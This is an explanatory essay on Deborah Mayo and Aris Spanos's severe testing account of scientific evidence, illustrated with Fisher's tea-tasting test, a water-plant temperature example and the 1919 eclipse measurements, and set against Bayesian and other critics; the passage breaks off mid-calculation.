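# Severe testing as an account of when a scientific model deserves trust

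## What it means to test a model, and the terms used

Severe testing is an account of scientific evidence on which data give good reason to accept a claim only if the claim has passed a test that would probably have exposed any flaws in it. The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the econometrician Aris Spanos developed the account from an idea of Karl Popper's. Its main rival is the Bayesian view, which measures a claim's standing by its probability given the evidence. Suppose a model of an epidemic agrees with the data so far. Both views explain when that agreement is a reason to rely on the model for something new.

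Sometimes it is no reason at all, because the agreement was bound to come about. Suppose four rolls of a die give 3, 1, 6 and 2, and someone proposes that the rolls follow a cubic curve, y = a + bx + cx² + dx³, where x is the number of the roll and y the result. The curve has four adjustable numbers. The four rolls supply four equations for them, and those equations have exactly one solution:

y = 28 − (251/6)x + (39/2)x² − (8/3)x³

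This curve passes through all four points without error. For the fifth roll it gives −27.

A curve of this form can fit any of the 1,296 possible sequences of four rolls exactly (for some sequences the higher coefficients are zero). A straight line has only two adjustable numbers, and just 12 of the sequences lie exactly on one, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 or four sixes. An exact fit by a line would therefore at least call for an explanation, but the cubic's does not, because a cubic would have fitted whatever was rolled. The same holds for larger data sets, since a polynomial of degree n can always pass through n + 1 points, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistics* (2014) notes. Fitelson and Sharber, in *Some Remarks on the Model Selection Problem*, call such a curve a "crazy hypothesis" because such curves tend to do very badly on new data.

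One remedy is to penalize a model for its flexibility. Forster and Sober (1994), in *How to Tell When Simpler, More Unified, or Less Ad Hoc Theories…*, discuss a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike that gives an estimate of how well a fitted curve will predict. The estimate is the curve's fit to the data minus a fixed penalty for each adjustable number. This penalty accounts for flexibility that the modeller declares, but not for flexibility in the choice of data.

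Between 2007 and 2010, more than 100 patients signed up for trials at Duke University that were supposed to match chemotherapy to each patient's tumour using a prediction model. Mayo recounts in *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018) that a student had warned that the developers, when they checked the model, kept only the samples that fitted it best and removed over half of the original ones. Researchers at another cancer centre repeated the check with separate data for fitting and testing, and the model did no better than chance. The model had agreed with its developers' data, but their selection of samples had left hardly any opportunity for disagreement.

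### The vocabulary, on five cups of tea

We need probabilities to say how easily a false claim could have produced the same agreement. The classic example comes from Ronald Fisher, the founder of modern significance tests. In the 1920s Muriel Bristol-Roach refused a cup of tea from Fisher because he had put the milk in first, and he set out to test whether she could taste the difference. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's version, a student claims to be able to taste this difference. The experimenter prepares five cups, tossing a fair coin for each to decide whether the milk or the tea goes in first. The student identifies the order correctly for all five.

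A *statistical model* is the set of probability distributions that the analyst is prepared to consider for the data. Here the analyst assumes that the student has a fixed chance θ of being right, the same for every cup, and that her answers are independent of one another. The unknown θ is the model's *parameter*. The probability of k right answers out of five is then

P(k; θ) = C(5, k) · θᵏ · (1 − θ)⁵⁻ᵏ

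where C(5, k) counts the ways in which k right answers can fall among five cups. A *hypothesis* is a claim about the parameter. The *null hypothesis*, that nothing is going on, is that the student is guessing, so θ = 1/2. The *alternative hypothesis* is that she has some skill. To keep the arithmetic short, let skill mean θ = 3/4.

The *likelihood* of a hypothesis is the probability it assigns to the observed data. Five right answers have probability 1/32, about 3%, if she is guessing, and 243/1,024, about 24%, if she is skilled. A likelihood is not the probability that the hypothesis is true. After five right answers, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is θ = 1, that she never makes a mistake, but few people would believe that after only five cups. The cubic through the die rolls also has a high likelihood because it fits the data exactly. The statistician George Barnard observed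 that such a hypothesis is always available, namely that things had to turn out just as they did. Mayo uses this point to criticize accounts of evidence that only compare likelihoods. Her reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews accepts the point but replies that every school of statistics has to deal with models that have as many parameters as data points.

The *p-value* is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as far from expectation as the one observed:

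p = P(d(X) ≥ d(x₀); H₀)

H₀ is the null hypothesis, x₀ is the observed data, X is the data the experiment could have produced, and d measures how far data are from what H₀ predicts. In the tea test, d is the number of right answers. Five right out of five gives p = 1/32. Four right would have given p = 6/32, or 19%, because a guesser gets four or five right that often. More right answers do not necessarily give a smaller p-value if the number of trials is also larger. In one of Mayo's examples, nine right out of sixteen gives a p-value of 0.4.

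Suppose a tester decides in advance to reject the null hypothesis whenever the p-value is 5% or less, the customary level. Rejecting the null hypothesis when it is true, and so crediting a guesser with skill, is a *type I error*. Failing to reject it when the alternative is true, and so missing a skilled taster, is a *type II error*. With five cups, only a perfect score gives a p-value of 5% or less, so the probability of a type I error is 3%. But a student with θ = 3/4 gets a perfect score only 24% of the time. That 24% is the *power* of the test, the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when the alternative is true. The probability of a type II error is the remaining 76%, which makes this a poor test for finding skilled tasters.

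If the tester requires only four right answers out of five, power rises to 63%, but the probability of a type I error rises to 19%. *Statistical Significance Revisited* (Machete, 2026) examines the same trade-off in recent proposals to lower the customary significance level from 5% to 0.5%, which would reduce false discoveries but miss more real effects. More data ease the trade-off. With fifteen cups and at least twelve right answers required, the probability of a type I error is 1.8% and the power is 46%, both better than with five cups and a perfect score.

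None of these figures is the probability that the student is guessing. To calculate that, one needs a *prior probability* for each hypothesis, from before the tasting. Let the prior probability of skill be 1/3 and that of guessing 2/3. The *Bayes factor* is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under the other, and Bayes' theorem multiplies the prior odds by it:

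odds of skill after the data = (243/1,024 ÷ 1/32) × (1/3 ÷ 2/3) ≈ 7.6 × 0.5 = 3.8

The *posterior probability* of skill, its probability given the data, is therefore 243/307, or 79%, and that of guessing is 21%. Reading the p-value of 3% as the probability of guessing would understate that probability by a factor of seven. The posterior also depends on the prior. With a prior of 1 in 100, the same five cups give a 7% probability of skill.

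| Right answers | Probability if guessing | Probability if skilled | p-value | Bayes factor, skill against guessing | Posterior probability of skill (prior 1/3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3.1% | 0.1% | 100% | 0.03 | 2% |
| 1 | 15.6% | 1.5% | 97% | 0.09 | 4% |
| 2 | 31.3% | 8.8% | 81% | 0.28 | 12% |
| 3 | 31.3% | 26.4% | 50% | 0.84 | 30% |
| 4 | 15.6% | 39.6% | 19% | 2.5 | 56% |
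| 5 | 3.1% | 23.7% | 3% | 7.6 | 79% |

With four right answers, a tester working at the 5% level does not reject guessing, but a Bayesian with this prior already thinks skill is somewhat more likely than not.

### From Popper to Mayo

Popper began from David Hume's problem of induction, which is that no number of past observations can establish a general law. In *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934, in English 1959), he replied that science can do without such proof. Scientists put forward conjectures and try to refute them, and a theory that survives a serious attempt is *corroborated*. Popper refused to treat corroboration as a kind of probability, because he valued theories that rule out a great deal. Such theories can be wrong in many ways, which makes them improbable from the start.

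But he had no satisfactory account of what makes an attempt at refutation severe. According to Mayo, he came to favour a definition that required a result no existing theory predicted. The philosopher John Worrall pointed out that, under this definition, once one theory predicts a result, the result can't support any later theory. Worrall proposed asking instead whether the theorist had used the data to build the theory. By that standard the data don't support the cubic, but Mayo thinks the standard excludes too much. Someone who counts the people in a room and then states their number has built the claim from the data, but the count is still good evidence for it.

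Statisticians had meanwhile been working on refutation by degrees, since most scientific hypotheses make some observations improbable rather than impossible. The encyclopedia entry *Statistics, Foundations of* quotes Fisher's reasoning for such cases: "Either an exceedingly rare chance has occurred, or the theory is not true." The tea test shows a gap in this argument. If the student is guessing, every exact sequence of five answers has probability 1/32, including right, wrong, right, right, wrong, but nobody would reject guessing after seeing that one. Five right answers in a row count against guessing because skill would make them more probable.

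Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson made the alternative hypothesis an explicit part of testing. Pearson had begun to doubt the justification of the tests then in use, and in 1926 he wrote to Neyman, who was in Poland and was the stronger mathematician. In 1931, Neyman reported a test that would reject the true hypothesis more often than some of the false ones. By 1933 they had shown that, for choosing between two fully specified hypotheses, the test that rejects the null hypothesis when the likelihood ratio is high enough has the greatest power of all tests with the same probability of type I error. Fisher disliked the use of an alternative hypothesis and, as Machete relates, accused the pair of mental confusion in 1955.

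Neyman regarded tests as rules of behaviour. Over many shipments, a buyer who follows a good rule will seldom send back sound bolts. Mayo and Spanos (2011), in *Error Statistics*, accept that justification for bolts but think it inadequate for science, where the aim is usually to learn about the case at hand. For example, a low error rate across thousands of students does not by itself explain why this student's five cups are evidence about her.

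In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo responded by reinterpreting the same error probabilities as measures of how capable a test was of revealing a particular mistake. In her view, this capability supplies what Popper's notion of severity had lacked. That book used statistics to address problems in the philosophy of science, and her 2018 book applied the philosophy to statisticians' disputes over p-values and over findings that fail to replicate. She remarks in the later book that no school of statistics has explicitly made severity its goal. Her account is therefore a reinterpretation of Fisher's and Neyman and Pearson's tools, and many of their users would not recognise it as their own.

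### Well tested or highly probable

Mayo and Spanos hold that a claim deserves trust when it is well tested, meaning that the data agree with it and the method would very probably have produced worse agreement if the claim were false. They use probability to describe the method, whereas Bayesians assign it to the claim itself and trust the claim to the degree that it is probable given the data and what people knew beforehand. In the student's case, a severe tester would report that a guesser does worse than she did 31 times out of 32. A Bayesian who started with a one in three probability that she has the skill would now report a probability of 79%.

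The question matters for proposals to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, because such a proof holds only relative to a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect the world. If that model fits past data only in the way the cubic fits four rolls of a die, the system can be dangerous even if the proof contains no errors.

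## The severe testing requirement and how severity is calculated

Mayo states her principle in a weak and a strong form. According to the weak form, data are no evidence for a claim if the method was practically guaranteed to find agreement with the claim whether or not it was true. Mayo calls such cases "bad evidence, no test", and they include both the cubic through the die rolls and the Duke prediction model. Readers who reject the rest of her philosophy can still accept the weak form, which she thinks is surprisingly useful.

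Under the strong form, data count in favour of a claim when a test that was highly capable of finding flaws in the claim has found few or none. Mayo differs here from Popper, who held that corroboration only recorded how a theory had fared so far and did not justify relying on it. In *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, Mayo and Spanos (2006) argue that passing such a test does justify relying on a claim, provided the tester can show that the test was this capable. They accept that showing this requires an inductive argument.

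They turn the strong form into two conditions. A claim C passes a severe test T with data x₀ if

- S1: x₀ agrees with C, and
- S2: if C were false, T would very probably have given a result that agreed less well with C than x₀ does.

The *severity* with which C passes is the probability in S2:

SEV(T, x₀, C) = P(T gives a result agreeing less well with C than x₀ does; C is false)

Severity depends on the test, the data and the claim together, so it isn't a property of the test or the claim alone. The same readings from the same instrument can test one claim thoroughly and another hardly at all. Mayo (2022), in *Insevere Tests of Severe Testing*, points out that even a claim we already know to be true gets low severity from a bad test, so anyone who infers the claim from that test reaches a true conclusion for a bad reason.

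### Why a low error rate is not enough

S2 is closely related to the error rates of Neyman and Pearson. A method that often passes false claims cannot satisfy S2, so severity requires a good record over repeated use. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, denies that such a record is sufficient.

The statistician Joseph Kadane describes a coin that lands tails 5% of the time and a rule that rejects the null hypothesis of a diabetes study whenever the coin lands tails. The rule has the conventional 5% probability of a type I error, although it uses no data from patients. Kadane considers this perhaps the most damaging criticism of significance tests. Mayo replies that the rule isn't a test, because tails does not disagree with any hypothesis about diabetes. In her terms, it fails S1. Its power is also 5%, however well the treatment works.

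David Cox, who defended error probabilities himself, published a subtler case in 1958. An experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose between two instruments, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 1,000. Suppose the null hypothesis is that some quantity is zero, and the reading is 2. The p-value is 2.3% with the precise instrument and 49.9% with the imprecise one. Averaged over the coin toss, it is 26%, which is how often the whole procedure would give a reading of 2 or more if the quantity were zero. But the experimenter knows which instrument produced the reading, and 26% is far from the p-value for either one. Erich Lehmann, who wrote the standard textbook on Neyman and Pearson's theory, accepted that the average might matter to someone inspecting shipments, but for scientific work he preferred the error rate of the instrument actually used.

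An error rate is relevant to a particular inference when it describes what the test behind that inference could have revealed. Mayo and Spanos give the example of a student who gets a very high score on a hard exam. The score is evidence that she has mastered the material, because gaps in her knowledge would almost certainly have lowered it.

### The water plant

Mayo's standard example is an accident at a water plant. The staff have repaired the cooling system, which is meant to keep the mean temperature of the discharged water at or below about 150 degrees Fahrenheit. A mean above 153 would be an emergency for the ecosystem. The staff take 100 readings at random times. Single readings vary with a known standard deviation σ of 10 degrees, but the average of n readings varies much less. Its standard deviation, called the *standard error*, is

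σ/√n = 10/√100 = 1 degree

The sample mean X̄ is normally distributed around the true mean μ. The null hypothesis is that μ is at most 150, and the alternative is that μ is higher. The staff will reject the null hypothesis if the sample mean is 152 or more, which is two standard errors above 150. This rule keeps the probability of a type I error at about 2%.

The sample mean is 152. This agrees with the claim that μ is above 150, so S1 holds. For S2, suppose the claim is false. If μ were 150, the sample mean would have been lower than 152 with probability 0.98, and if μ were below 150, this probability would be higher. The severity for "above 150" is therefore 0.98.

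The staff also want to know how far above 150 the water is. The claim "above 151" is false if μ has any value up to and including 151. Of all these values, 151 itself makes a high sample mean most probable, so the calculation uses it as the hardest case:

SEV(μ > 151) = P(X̄ ≤ 152; μ = 151) = P(Z ≤ 1) = 0.84

Z is the distance of the sample mean from the true mean, in standard errors. For any value m and observed mean x̄, the formula is

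SEV(μ > m) = Φ((x̄ − m) / (σ/√n))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

| Claim about the true mean | Severity if the sample mean is 152 | Severity if the sample mean is 153 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 149 | 0.999 | nearly 1 |
| above 150 | 0.98 | 0.999 |
| above 151 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| above 152 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| above 153 | 0.16 | 0.50 |

With a sample mean of 152, the staff have good grounds for saying that the water is too warm but none for declaring an emergency, because water with a true mean of 153 would have given a higher sample mean 84% of the time. An ordinary Neyman–Pearson test rejects the null hypothesis for a sample mean of either 152 or 153, but the severity for the claim that the true mean is above 151 rises from 0.84 to 0.98 between the two.

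Mayo sets no minimum severity that a claim must reach. She asks the tester to report at least one claim that the data fail to warrant, and suggests as a benchmark the claim that the true mean exceeds the observed one, which always has severity 0.5 in this test. She calls even a severity of 0.98 only an indication until someone has checked the assumptions behind the calculation, and cautions that one significant result does not establish a repeatable effect. In her story, the staff take another round of readings before they act.

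### What a non-significant result warrants

Now suppose the sample mean is 151. The p-value is 16%, and the staff do not reject the null hypothesis. This does not show that the water complies with the limit. The data agree with the claim that μ is at most 150 in the sense that the test did not reject it. A sample mean above 151 would agree less well, but if the true mean were just over 150, the sample mean would exceed 151 only about 16% of the time. The severity for "at most 150" is therefore only 0.16.

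They can still rule out larger excesses. The severity for an upper bound m is

SEV(μ ≤ m) = P(X̄ > 151; μ = m) = Φ((m − 151) / 1)

This gives a severity of 0.31 for "at most 150.5", 0.50 for "at most 151", 0.84 for "at most 152" and 0.98 for "at most 153". A tester who wants a severity of 0.95 can claim that the mean is at most 152.6. The result is therefore good evidence that there is no emergency.

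Mayo and Spanos think this kind of calculation could settle many disputes about risk regulation. When a company reports that a study found no significant increase in some risk, the study gives grounds for ruling out only the increases it would very probably have detected. Readers should ask which increases those are instead of taking the result as proof of safety.

### Power, confidence intervals and p-values

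Neyman warned in the 1950s against treating a failure to reject as confirmation without first looking at the test's power. But power depends on the cut-off for rejection, here 152, and not on how far below it the result fell. The water test's power against a true mean of 152 is 0.5, whether the sample mean is 151.9 or 149. Both results are non-significant, but the severity for "at most 152" is 0.54 with a sample mean of 151.9 and 0.999 with one of 149.

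When a test rejects, high power weakens the case for a large effect. The water test has power 0.84 against a true mean of 153, because water that warm would usually produce a sample mean above 152. For the same reason, if the sample mean is 152, the claim that the true mean is above 153 has a severity of only 0.16.

For the same p-value, a larger sample gives lower severity to the claim that the true mean exceeds 150 by a given amount. Suppose that three studies each find a sample mean exactly two standard errors above 150, giving each a p-value of about 2%. With 25 readings, the sample mean is 154 and the severity for the claim that the true mean is above 151 is 0.93. With 400 readings, the sample mean is 151 and the severity falls to 0.50. With 10,000 readings, the sample mean is 150.2 and the severity is practically zero. Yet Rosenthal and Gaito, whom Mayo and Spanos cite, found in 1963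 that psychologists tended to take the same p-value as stronger evidence against the null hypothesis when the sample was larger.

Confidence intervals come closer to severity. The 95% interval for a sample mean of 152 runs from about 150 to 154, and statisticians justify it by saying that 95% of intervals constructed this way contain the true value. The mathematics is the same as for severity, since the claim that μ exceeds the lower end of the interval has severity 0.975. But 150.5 and 153 both lie inside the interval and count equally as values that the data do not exclude, while the claims "μ is above 150.5" and "μ is above 153" have severities of 0.93 and 0.16. Some statisticians report the intervals for every confidence level at once, as a "confidence distribution". Mayo would only adjust how these distributions are interpreted, and is unsure whether the adjustment is large or small.

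The severity for "above m" is one minus the p-value that a test of "at most m" would have given. Mayo grants that, formally, severity may be no more than a rule of thumb for avoiding misreadings of existing methods, and says the novelty is in the philosophy. In the water example, if every value of μ had been equally probable beforehand, the posterior probability of "above 151" would equal the severity, 0.84. This match depends on the flat prior and the normal distribution. The tea test had neither, and its severity and posterior probability differed.

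Cella and Martin (2023), in *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances*, share Mayo's aim but doubt that error probabilities can express it. They object to confidence distributions because the numbers for a claim and its denial must add to 1, so weak support for one becomes strong support for the other. Severity has the same property in the water test: with a sample mean of 152, "above 153" gets 0.16 and "at most 153" gets 0.84. Mayo and Spanos say this does not hold in general, and that a claim and its denial can both lack high severity, but they leave the full logic to future work. Cella and Martin instead give each claim two numbers, one for how compatible it is with the data and one for how far the data support it.

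### Normal temperatures and risky predictions

Van Dongen, Sprenger and Wagenmakers (2022), in *A Bayesian perspective on severity*, use the water plant example to criticize Mayo's account. If the normal temperature were 100 degrees instead of 150, and the sample mean were again 152, the severity for "above 153" would still be 0.16. But water 52 degrees above normal and within a degree of the emergency level plainly calls for action. They conclude that a theory of severe testing must take account of the normal state of affairs, and that Mayo's does not.

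Mayo answers that anyone who infers a mean above 153 from a sample mean of 152 is using a procedure that would be wrong 84% of the time if the true mean were 153. Many values, including 153 and 154, fit the data far better than 100 does, so comparing a value with a sufficiently bad rival would make it easy to find evidence for exaggerated effects. She adds that the normal value stays in the analysis because it is part of the test statistic.

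That last point does not help her much, because the normal value enters the test statistic but cancels out when one calculates the severity for "above 153". Van Dongen and colleagues are therefore right about the formula, but they are wrong to count this as a fault, since whether the water is above 153 does not depend on its usual temperature. The need for action comes from other claims, such as "above 149", which has severity 0.999 in both versions of the story. If 149 degrees is disastrous for a river that is normally at 100, the plant has enough evidence to act.

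Their other complaint is that severity ignores how risky a hypothesis is. They borrow an example from the psychologist Paul Meehl. One forecaster predicts rain in Turin on three days of next month, and another names the three days. Of the 2³⁰ possible patterns of wet and dry days in a 30-day month, 4,060 fit the vaguer forecast and only one fits the precise forecast, so success with the precise forecast is more impressive. They also think a test can be severe only relative to a rival hypothesis. If the only alternative to "90% of swans are white" is "all swans are black", they say, observing a single white swan is a stringent test.

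Mayo replies that a hypothesis is risky only in relation to a test, and that error probabilities already include the risk. Meehl's example supports this if the claim is that the forecaster has real skill. A precise forecast would succeed by luck less often, so its success lets the claim pass with higher severity. She rejects the swan example outright. Seeing a white swan refutes "all swans are black", but the sighting would be just as unsurprising if 60% of swans were white, so it does little to show that the figure is 90%.

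The complaint is still partly right. With a sample mean of 152, the claim that the water is above 100 degrees has a severity of practically 1, but the staff learn almost nothing from it. They would learn a great deal from the claim that the mean is exactly 152, but that claim cannot pass severely, because a mean of 152.01 would have produced much the same data. Mayo therefore limits such inferences to ranges of values. Severity measures how well the data warrant a claim, but investigators need some other way to decide which claims are worth testing. Van Dongen and colleagues want to redefine severity in Bayesian terms so that it includes that choice.

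### Whether severity improves with more data

Glymour (2026), in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior*, argues that severity does not converge as data accumulate, although one would expect a good measure of evidence to do so. The power of a test against a given alternative approaches 1 as the sample grows, because the cut-off stays fixed while the distribution of the test statistic moves away from it. Severity instead uses the observed result as its cut-off, which moves with the distribution. Glymour concludes that severity is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 at every sample size, so a value of 0.1 is always as likely as 0.9. On this argument, more data help only if the tester also keeps raising the severity a claim must reach.

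The derivation assumes that the observed result comes from a population whose mean is exactly m, the value in the claim "above m". To see what happens otherwise, call the true mean t. The sample mean is then t + Zσ/√n, where Z is a standard normal variable, and putting this into the formula for severity gives

SEV(μ > m) = Φ(Z + √n(t − m)/σ)

If t equals m, the second term is zero for every n. What remains is Φ(Z), which is uniformly distributed, as Glymour says. If t is greater than m, the second term grows without limit and the severity tends to 1. If t is less than m, it tends to 0. So severity does converge, to the right answer, except when the true mean lies exactly on the boundary of the claim. With a true mean of 152 and the water plant's standard deviation, the median severities are as follows:

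| Readings | "above 151" (true) | "above 152" (false by no margin) | "above 153" (false) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 400 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 900 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.001 |

Ordinary p-values behave the same way. When the true mean equals the tested value, they are uniformly distributed however large the sample. Glymour finds a contrast between severity and power because he considers power when the truth lies away from the tested value, and severity when the truth lies exactly on the boundary.

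His result does mean that someone who accepts every claim with a severity of at least 0.95 will wrongly accept "above 152" 5% of the time if the true mean is exactly 152, no matter how many readings they take. Raising the threshold as the sample grows would fix this, much as lowering the significance level does in an ordinary test. The error is small, because the true mean is immeasurably close to values above 152. Convergence is also slow when the true mean is close to 152. If it were 152.1, the median severity for "above 152" would reach 0.95 only after about 27,000 readings.

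### Severity without a number

Mayo intends the requirement to apply even to claims that do not come with a known standard deviation, as most scientific claims do not. In her favourite example, she weighs herself before a trip to Britain on two scales at home and one at her doctor's office. The three agree closely, and all register three extra pounds when she holds three copies of her one-pound book. After the trip, all three show that she has gained four to five pounds, while the books weigh the same as before. She concludes that she has gained about four pounds.

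She has no probability to attach to this conclusion, but it passes severely because if one scale had gone wrong, the others or the books would very probably have shown it. The conclusion could be false only if all three scales were right about objects of known weight but wrong about her by similar amounts. It is also more reliable than any single reading behind it. Mayo calls this "lift-off" and contrasts it with the assumption that an argument can be no stronger than its weakest premise. That assumption holds when each step depends on the one before, but here the readings can be checked against one another.

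An informal argument of this kind has to name the mistake that the test could have revealed. Mayo distinguishes four main kinds, each of which could occur at the water plant:

- The staff could mistake chance variation for a real effect, if the true mean is 150 and the sample happened to come out high.
- They could overstate the size of an effect, by announcing a mean above 153 when the sample mean is 152.
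- They could rely on a statistical model whose assumptions are false. If they took all 100 readings on one hot afternoon, the readings would not be independent and the standard error would not be 1 degree.
- They could draw the wrong conclusion about the world from a correct statistical result, for instance that the repair has failed, when the river water entering the plant was unusually warm.

The severities in the tables concern chance variation and the size of the effect. Checking the model's assumptions requires separate tests. To find out whether the repair failed, the staff would have to measure something else, such as the temperature of the incoming water.

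## From raw data to theory: the levels at which a test can fail

The severity of 0.98 at the water plant holds only if the thermometers worked and the staff recorded 100 independent readings. Most scientific tests need much more groundwork, because theories make predictions about things that nobody can record directly. Einstein's general theory of relativity, completed in 1915, predicts that light just grazing the Sun bends by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). The astronomers who tested this at the solar eclipse of 29 May 1919 brought back glass photographic plates showing small, sometimes smeared, images of stars, none of them at the Sun's edge, where the prediction applied. They first had to turn the plates into a number they could compare with 1.75, and they could go wrong at every step.

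The philosopher Patrick Suppes (1962), in *Models of Data*, set out these steps using an experiment on learning. On each trial, a person presses one of two keys, and a light then comes on above the correct key. According to the theory, the probability p of pressing a given key rises to (1 − θ)p + θ when the light above that key comes on and falls to (1 − θ)p when the other light does, where θ is the person's learning rate. The theory describes infinite sequences of trials, but the experimenter has data from perhaps 40 people, with 600 trials each. The data list only which key was pressed and which light came on, and do not include θ.

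Suppes put two models between the theory and the list. The *experimental model* restates the theoretical question for this experiment, with its 600 trials and chosen probabilities of reward. The *data model* is the recorded sequences in a form that the experimenter can compare with a prediction. The sequences must first pass statistical tests of whether the rewards followed the same probabilities for everyone and on every trial, whatever came before. Below these, Suppes placed experimental design, such as deciding at random which key is which, and then background conditions such as noise, smells and the time of day.

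Suppose a press of the left key should earn a reward with probability 0.6. Some experimenters rewarded exactly six of every ten such presses. The average is right, but independent rewards would produce exactly six in a block of ten only 25% of the time, and would do so in 30 consecutive blocks about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. A person who noticed the pattern could predict the last rewards in each block. If people then learned faster than the theory allows, the reward schedule could be at fault. Suppes concluded that trouble at any level below the top counts against the experiment, not the theory. He later objected, in *The Structure of Theories and the Analysis of Data*, to the "unrealistic simplicity" of the usual philosophical picture, in which a theory is a logical system plus rules that tie its terms to observations.

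Mayo adopted this hierarchy in her 1996 book and used it to organise the mistakes an experimenter can make. In her version, the experimental model also specifies how to measure the fit between data and hypothesis, and with what error probabilities, so severity is calculated at this level. She also merged Suppes's two lowest levels, because a background condition that seems irrelevant, such as the sex of the experimenter, may turn out to need checking.

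| Level | Question | What can go wrong | Check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primary question | Is the hypothesis true, and does it explain the effect? | The hypothesis is false, or something else causes the effect | Split the question into smaller ones and test each, including rival causes |
| Experimental model | What should this experiment show if the hypothesis is true? | The experiment could not have revealed the error | Calculate how often the test would miss the error |
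| Data model | What result do the raw records give, and do they meet the test's assumptions? | Readings depend on one another, or an instrument shifted | Test the records statistically and compare them with control records |
| Design and background conditions | Did the procedure control everything else that matters? | Heat, noise or biased selection affects the records | Randomise, calibrate, or measure the disturbance and subtract it |

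### The eclipse test, level by level

The primary question in 1919 was how much light bends near the Sun, and it had three candidate answers. Light might not bend at all. If it had weight and obeyed Newton's law in ordinary flat space, it would bend by 0.87 arcseconds at the Sun's edge. Einstein's prediction was twice that and had no adjustable numbers. Mayo splits the inquiry into two stages, first determining the size of the deflection and then its cause.

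For the experimental model, the astronomers needed to know what they should see on a plate. The deflection is inversely proportional to a star's distance from the Sun's centre, and the nearest usable stars were about two solar radii out. There Einstein's theory predicts a shift of roughly one arcsecond, or 0.015 millimetres on the plate. The astronomers had no usable stars at the Sun's edge, so they had to calculate the deflection there from the shifts of these stars. They also had to measure the difference between their estimate and each prediction in standard errors.

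The design had to suit a total eclipse lasting about five minutes. Frank Dyson, the Astronomer Royal, had noticed that the Sun would be in front of an unusually bright group of stars. He sent Andrew Crommelin and Charles Davidson from Greenwich to Sobral in Brazil with two telescopes, a wide-field instrument called an astrograph and a smaller one with a 4-inch lens. Arthur Eddington of Cambridge took another astrograph to Principe, an island off West Africa. All three telescopes lay flat, and each received its light from a moving mirror. The astronomers knew in advance that heat might distort the mirrors.

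To build the data model, they compared each eclipse plate with a plate of the same stars taken at night, when the Sun was elsewhere. A star can shift between two plates for reasons unrelated to gravity. The plates may be off-centre or slightly rotated, and a change of focus can enlarge the whole picture. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020), in *The 1919 Eclipse Results that Verified General Relativity and Their Later Detractors*, repeated the calculation from the published measurements. For a star at position (x, y), the shifts in the two directions are

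Dx = a·x + b·y + c + α·Ex

Dy = d·x + e·y + f + α·Ey

The constants a to f allow for differences in centring, rotation and scale. Ex and Ey describe the pattern of shifts that gravity would produce, so that α is the deflection at the Sun's edge. Each of the seven good 4-inch plates showed seven stars, so each plate gives 14 equations for seven unknowns. The cubic through four die rolls was bound to fit because it had as many unknowns as equations. With more equations than unknowns, there may be no exact solution, and the size of the mismatch helps to show how far to trust α.

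A change of scale is the most dangerous of these errors. It moves the outermost stars most, whereas gravity moves the innermost stars most, so astronomers need stars at several distances to tell the two apart. At Principe, cloud left Eddington with two usable plates of five stars each, too few to fix the scale reliably. He instead took the scale from plates of a different part of the sky, photographed at both Oxford and Principe. This made his task easier, because the largest relative shift he had to measure under Einstein's theory rose from 0.67 to 1.2 arcseconds. But he had to assume that the scale was the same during the eclipse as on the nights those plates were taken. Eddington admitted that he had thought the method too risky before he saw his eclipse plates, but he defended it by pointing out that the temperature on the island had hardly varied and that the cloud had kept the Sun off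 his mirror.

The 4-inch telescope gave a deflection of 1.98 arcseconds with a standard error of 0.18, and Principe gave 1.61 with a standard error of 0.45. The formula used for the water plant gives these severities:

| Claim about the deflection at the Sun's edge | 4-inch telescope, Sobral | Astrograph, Principe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| above 0 | nearly 1 | 0.9998 |
| above 0.87 (Newtonian value) | nearly 1 | 0.95 |
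| above 1.5 | 0.996 | 0.60 |
| above 1.75 (Einstein's value) | 0.90 | 0.38 |

The 4-inch plates provided most of the evidence against the Newtonian value. The Principe plates show well enough that light bends, but they are only moderate evidence against that value, and even this depends on Eddington's assumption about the scale.

### The discarded plates

The astrograph at Sobral produced 16 usable plates, which gave a deflection of 0.93 arcseconds, close to the Newtonian prediction. The astronomers reported this result but set it aside. In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that these plates were about as good as the ones from Principe, and that Eddington's bias in favour of Einstein had affected how he treated the evidence. Popular books repeated the charge until many readers believed Eddington had faked the result.

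Kennefick (2007), in *Not Only Because of Theory*, went through the letters and worksheets and found that Eddington had not made the decision to reject the Sobral astrograph's result. Dyson's team at Greenwich measured the Sobral plates, and Dyson, who was sceptical of Einstein's theory, appears to have rejected the result himself. His first draft of the report averaged the results of the two Sobral telescopes to get 1.83 arcseconds. Eddington objected, partly "because it makes the mean come so near the truth". He had also discarded a plate of his own that gave 2.9 arcseconds, because its error was too large.

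The letters clear Eddington of the main charge, but they do not show that the plates were bad. The best evidence that they were bad dates from before anyone had measured a deflection. At three in the morning on 30 May, the observers at Sobral developed four of the astrograph's plates and found that the focus had changed badly. They thought the Sun had heated the mirror and caused the change, and they doubted the plates would be of much use. By July the telescope was back in focus, although nobody had adjusted it. Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody add that the last four plates of the series disagree sharply with the first twelve.

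Poor focus matters most if it also changed the scale. The Greenwich team measured these plates in only one direction, and Kennefick draws attention to a short passage in their report that shows how much then depended on the scale. Averaged over the 16 plates, and in the units of the measuring machine, the measurements came down to

α + 0.243e = 0.0435

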